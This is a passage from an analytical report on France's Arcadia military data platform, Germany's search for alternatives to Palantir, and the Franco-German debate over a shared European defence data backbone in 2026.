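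The Wald Brief describes an earlier French programme, Artemis, as a sovereign rival to Palantir that suffered years of delays and political embarrassment.

The biggest technical difference from Maven is that Arcadia links command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network, while Maven is more centralised. In a mesh, each point can pass data to several others, so a brigade that loses contact with headquarters can go on working with its own server and those of its neighbours. French officials consider this more resilient, which makes sense in a war where the enemy jams radio links. While a link is down, however, the copies of the map on either side of it diverge, and the software has to reconcile them afterwards. A server in a vehicle also has much less computing power than a data centre, which limits the AI models it can run.

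The French army first tried Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, according to UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*. The army then planned to take it to NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026, where allies check whether their systems can exchange data. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French army, called Arcadia "our response to Maven".

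No results from the three exercises appear to be public. A good result in Poland would show that Arcadia can exchange data with allied systems, but not that it can find the right targets under attack. The French designed Arcadia to meet NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards, which govern how allied forces connect their networks. Palantir says Maven follows the same principles and is moving towards full certification. On the public evidence, neither system has a clear advantage in connecting to allies.

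### The move away from Palantir

By July both countries' domestic intelligence services had chosen the French company ChapsVision over Palantir. ChapsVision is seven years old and has bought 29 other firms, whose products it combines in a program called ArgonOS, Bloomberg reported in *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (The Star). The German service, the BfV, wants to use ArgonOS to analyse large amounts of data from its own databases, open sources and the darknet, according to Defence24's *Germany turns away from Palantir*.

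The French service, the DGSI, signed a three-year extension with Palantir in December 2025, so the American software could remain in use until about the end of 2028. TNW's report that both services had already dropped Palantir is therefore premature in the French case. Pierre Lucotte, deputy chief executive of Palantir France, said the company had been told that the next renewal would go to a French provider. He complained that the government had let everyone believe the contract ended "on the spot".

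Accounts of the German decision differ. Bloomberg, citing Politico, reported that ChapsVision would replace a Palantir contract at the BfV. Startmag's *This is how Germany snubs Palantir*, which cites the German media WDR, NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung, describes Palantir only as an unsuccessful bidder. The BfV declined to comment to Bloomberg, but its president, Sinan Selen, had said in December that the agency intended to focus on European alternatives.

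The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, separately reached a similar decision. In April Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, the head of their cyber command, ruled out buying Maven for the time being, according to the Reuters report *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) in The Straits Times. His reason, quoted by Rommen, was that giving industry staff access to the national database was "simply inconceivable" at the moment.

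Taken literally, Daum's rule applies to any supplier's staff, whether American, French or German. If the Bundeswehr applies it only to Americans, the real criterion is nationality. Suppliers often send engineers to work with the customer's data because each army stores its information differently. If the Bundeswehr applies the rule to all suppliers, it will need its own specialists to adapt the software, and they are hard to recruit.

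Palantir has answered mostly by pointing to its record. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, compared the German debate to "conversations about witchcraft" and argued that the software had been proven on every serious battlefield. Lucotte said that Palantir and sovereignty are compatible and that the company can give the security guarantees Europeans want. Richard Barrons, a retired British general, told Bloomberg that it would be "crazy" to exclude Palantir and give up world-leading capabilities.

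These are good arguments about quality. Even Loïc Mougeolle, who heads the French competitor Comand AI, concedes that European military software is not yet world-class. But the arguments do not remove the concern raised by the American order to Anthropic in June. Even if Palantir promises to keep German data in Germany, it cannot guarantee that Washington will never give it a similar order.

Choosing a European supplier does not settle every objection to this software. DW reports that in 2023, after a complaint about Hesse's police law, Germany's Constitutional Court essentially declared the indiscriminate automated evaluation of data unconstitutional. That ruling concerned the police, not the army, but it would apply equally to a French program and to Palantir's.

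### The armaments dialogue, the combat standard and the tank programme

No body is dedicated to the study of the backbone, which will most likely be handled in a new regular dialogue between the German state secretary for armament and innovation and the head of the DGA, the French arms procurement agency. The two officials will take turns hosting the dialogue, which will be held within the existing Franco-German Armament and Innovation Committee and cover "all relevant issues" of joint armament and defence innovation. The council did not say how often they would meet, and no account of a first meeting appears to be public.

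The dialogue brings together the two senior procurement officials, which could help because each country is about to sign its own contracts for the project. The French participant also knows the subject. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) notes that Patrick Pailloux, who took over the DGA after a cabinet decision in November 2025, previously ran the national cybersecurity agency and the technical operations of the foreign intelligence service. But the officials cannot overrule their ministers, and they have no common budget.

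The council made a firmer promise about aircraft, that France and Germany "will define" a European collaborative combat standard so that all European air systems can work together. It would let a French fighter pass a target to a German drone even if different companies built them and wrote their software. The two states want an open, modular architecture with shared interfaces, and will look for common technology to exchange information securely.

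The German translation of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council's text is unreliable here. The English text covers fighters, "collaborative combat aircraft" and "remote carriers". Collaborative combat aircraft are usually uncrewed jets that accompany a fighter, but the German translation describes them as crewed.

The standard keeps part of the FCAS programme alive after the joint fighter failed, and it avoids the question of who builds the aircraft. But it raises a similar question about the interfaces, because a company whose software already fits the standard has an advantage over one that has to rewrite its own. Germany has moved ahead with its own software. In early November the AI company Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code of MissionOSBw, an open operating system for combat aircraft missions, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems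 Nucleus* (2026). Having the code improves the German state's chances of getting other companies to develop the system further. It is unclear whether France has agreed to build the common standard around MissionOSBw or has a competing proposal. No draft of the standard appears to have been published.

The two states took a similar approach to tanks. The Main Ground Combat System (MGCS) is meant to replace the German Leopard 2 and the French Leclerc. At Nörvenich the governments promised a research programme on how armoured vehicles can fight together, including autonomous driving and sensors. They said it should reach "a proof-of-concept state", which normally means showing that an idea works, well before series production. The technology should fit both crewed and uncrewed tracked vehicles. The German defence ministry calls it platform-independent, so France and Germany could use it even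 if they bought different tanks.

In all three projects, as with reconnaissance satellites, the governments are avoiding the choice of a common manufacturer and concentrating on connecting their systems. These connections work only if both sides use the same version, and France and Germany have not yet said who will decide when to change it.

### The EU grant that Arcadia lost

France had already tried to make Arcadia a European project. In February 2026 the European Commission invited member states to propose European Defence Projects of Common Interest, large joint projects that can receive money from the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP). The programme has €1.5 billion in total, according to the Commission's *EDIP* (2026), and the Commission has set aside €325 million of that for these projects, according to a Commission release reproduced by Europalov.

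Member states submitted nine proposals by the end of May. On 3 July, two weeks before Nörvenich, the Commission accepted five and found that Arcadia and the other three did not yet meet all the criteria. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) gives two main reasons: the objectives were not clear enough, and the projects were not mature enough, including in their ambition to bring together "the diversity of relevant industrial players and solutions". The five accepted proposals each involved between 15 and 26 countries, but the Commission gave no number for Arcadia.

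One of the other three was a European Defence Data Space for AI, so the Commission turned down two military data projects in the same round, for the same stated reasons.

According to the German notes, as relayed by TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, Brussels had initially earmarked €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, and France tried unsuccessfully to keep the money. The grant money is about one per cent of the €325 million, and very little for a programme that La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) puts at billions of euros.

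The refusal was less final than the headlines suggested. In its July proposal, the Commission wrote that the four unsuccessful projects had "solid potential", might still receive EDIP money for further development, and could apply again in a later round. It is unclear how this fits with the lost €3.3 million. The grant may have depended on the status Arcadia failed to get, or the Commission may have later decided against it. In mid-October, La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) still reported that France had failed to secure European funding. The project had been judged too typically French for the time being, although around ten manufacturers from several countries were on the shortlist.

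Losing the status probably matters more to France than losing the money. Recognition as a European project would have helped France recruit partners, and more partners would have made the project look less French. The joint examination with Germany could help in the same way, if Germany wanted it to.

### The German notes of September

On 3 September 2026 Politico reported on internal German government notes in which officials worried that, with Arcadia, Germany would exchange its dependence on an American company for dependence on French ones. According to one note, working with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform". The officials also accepted that Germany would have to share information with the French system, and wanted anything Germany built to work with it.

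The notes record the views of officials, not a cabinet decision, and the German defence ministry declined to comment on them. They are still good evidence of how Berlin understood the July text. Officials preparing a national platform would have had good reason to insist on the words "comparable German solutions", because those words kept that platform under consideration.

The fear is reasonable in principle, because an army that has organised its data, training and procedures around one system cannot change it quickly, whatever the supplier's nationality. If France controlled Arcadia's development, the French armed forces would probably get the functions they needed first. France is a close ally, but Germany would be buying software for decades, so it would also have to consider what would happen if a future French government disagreed with it about a war.

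The BfV had just chosen ChapsVision, a French company, and the Bundeswehr was considering it too, so Germany's objection cannot be to French suppliers as such. As a ChapsVision customer, Germany writes the contract and can look for another supplier when it ends, whereas joining Arcadia, a French programme, at a late stage would mean accepting many decisions that others had already made.

The officials' description of the suppliers is less convincing. According to TNW, German officials wrote in their assessment that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies, and listed Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. The first three are French, but Airbus is a European group with headquarters in Toulouse, a legal seat in the Netherlands and a defence division based near Munich. France and Germany each own around 11 per cent of it. In the dispute over the FCAS fighter,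 Airbus represented German industry against France's Dassault.

The officials may have meant only the part of Airbus that works on Arcadia, which public reports do not identify. If that part's engineers and servers are in France and the contract is with the French state, Germany has little influence over the work despite owning a share of the group. If German sites took on some of the development, Airbus could become an argument for Germany joining. Airbus also shows how hard it is to make these distinctions, because it still uses Palantir's software in its aviation business.

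A wider disagreement over European preference lies behind the notes. In September Germany and eleven other states circulated a non-paper against the strict preference for European companies that France wants in future EU defence programmes. They argued that staying open to allies outside the EU sends an important signal, according to Euractiv's *12 Länder lehnen Frankreichs Vorstoß für eine Bevorzugung der EU im Verteidigungsbereich*. Germany is excluding an American company from its own battlefield software while opposing a general rule excluding non-EU companies. The two positions are compatible under Germany's usual approach, which leaves the choice to the buyer. France can reply that Germany benefits whenever European preference favours German companies.

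### The French case for Arcadia

France's first argument is that Arcadia already exists. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the French Senate in June that her ministry fully supported it as a sovereign system that would meet NATO standards and offer an alternative to Maven. French soldiers had used it in exercises, whereas almost nothing about the German platform was public. If Germany starts from scratch, both countries will pay for the same work, and other allies may meanwhile sign long contracts with Palantir.

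Justel also said that allies had told him they took Maven because they had no choice and would use a European alternative if countries managed to build one. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that the Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European alternative within two years, probably from a combination of Dutch and other European suppliers. He said that Europe has plenty of knowledge but that it is "very fragmented, and that is the problem". Separate French and German platforms would add to the fragmentation.

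The French also deny that Arcadia belongs to a fixed group of national companies. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the DGA, told Reuters that it would include several suppliers. La Lettre reported in October that Thales, ChapsVision and the Danish company Systematic were competing for the contracts, and that the armed forces wanted to open up the programme. In November the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures, so that start-ups and the defence ministry's AI agency could add their technology, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

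Open interfaces would ease some of the German concern, because Germany could replace a French component with one of its own, but they would not settle who decides on the interfaces. A contract for Systematic would show that a foreign company can win a substantial part of the work. A German company would have the same interest in that result as the German government.

France is less independent of American technology than its leaders' language implies. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reported that in October the chief of the French defence staff said Europeans could rely on neither China nor the United States to control their data. But RSIS notes that the American company Hewlett-Packard designed ASGARD, the French defence ministry's main AI supercomputer, which runs on Nvidia chips. France alone controls ASGARD, so an American order could not switch it off, but new chips for it would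 be subject to the same export limits as chips for Europe's civilian data centres. A German platform would have the same problem. Whether Arcadia uses ASGARD is not public.

### Two national programmes in the autumn

TNW reported that Merz and defence minister Boris Pistorius were due to discuss Arcadia in the second week of September. No result appears to be public. On 10 September, Daum told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools, most of them from German companies. He was optimistic about having a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full use in 2028.

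The evaluation was formally a *Markterkundung*, or market survey, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). A public buyer uses such a survey to learn what companies can offer before deciding what to order, so the survey does not oblige it to buy anything.

By November the Bundeswehr had narrowed the field to a handful of products, and Palantir was not among them, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The person said that these products would not match Palantir's capabilities but would be good enough and keep the data under national control. They should meet about 80 per cent of the Bundeswehr's needs within a year. This forecast comes from one anonymous source, and much depends on which functions would be missing. An army can manage without convenient reports for a while much more easily than without reliable identification of its own troops.

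Reuters did not identify the shortlisted products. Harici had earlier named three candidates for the Bundeswehr's cloud and AI project: the German companies Almato and Orcrist, and France's ChapsVision. It is unclear whether they are still being considered or whether this is exactly the same project. ChapsVision's chief executive, Silvano Sansoni, is preparing for the objection that it is foreign and wants to buy companies in other countries "to make sure we're German in Germany".

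The French military presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September. Lahousse told Reuters that the DGA planned to award at least some contracts by the end of the year and to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, expects the system to enter service no earlier than the end of 2027. Both dates can be right if selected units receive a first version in mid-2027 and the rest of the armed forces receive the system later.

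| | Arcadia | German data platform |
|---|---|---|
| Progress by November 2026 | Tested in exercises; first contracts planned by the end of the year | Handful of products on a shortlist |
| Possible suppliers | Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus have helped develop it; Systematic and ChapsVision are competing for contracts | Mostly German companies among the 30 surveyed; ChapsVision one of the few foreign ones |
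| First usable version | Mid-2027 | Prototype in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Wider use | End of 2027 at the earliest | 2028 |
| Cost | Billions of euros, according to La Lettre | Not public |

Under the two timetables, each contract France or Germany signs makes a single common platform less likely, because the company will build what that customer wants and changing the design later costs money. The timetables do offer a good opportunity for a joint test, because both countries should have something to connect by the middle of 2027. France and Germany could use NATO's interoperability exercise, which usually takes place in June, to test whether a German prototype and Arcadia can exchange data securely.

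Germany also has more possible "comparable solutions" than in July. In early November Helsing unveiled Clarity, a program for military intelligence. At the end of the month WirtschaftsWoche reported that the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall and Deutsche Telekom were developing a platform to protect critical infrastructure such as power stations and ports. *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026), a blog post summarising the report, says that Telekom is to sell the platform to civilian customers from the end of the first quarter of 2027, and that Rheinmetall says it already runs an early version for the Bundeswehr. The post also notes that nobody has seen the product yet and that nearly all the information comes from Rheinmetall. Telekom confirmed only the two companies' known cooperation on drone defence.

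The most interesting candidate, the DELTA battle management system, comes from Ukraine. Germany wants to develop it further with its Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026). Soldiers have used DELTA in a large war, an advantage that neither Arcadia nor a new German product can offer. DELTA therefore weakens the claim that Europeans must choose between Palantir and software without combat experience. Germany might still not buy it after a test, and the system would have to fit the Bundeswehr's weapons and security rules.

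In September, TNW described three possible outcomes. Arcadia could become one component of a larger European system, French and German technology could run side by side, or each country could have its own platform that exchanges data with the other's. The third currently looks the most likely. It matches the position in the German notes and would require the least agreement over suppliers. It would still fall short of the "European" backbone that the governments said they would examine, unless they also agreed on common security labels, data formats and rules for changing them.

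As of 5 December 2026, Berlin appears to have announced neither a winner for its own platform nor a decision on Arcadia. The two governments have published no findings from their joint examination.
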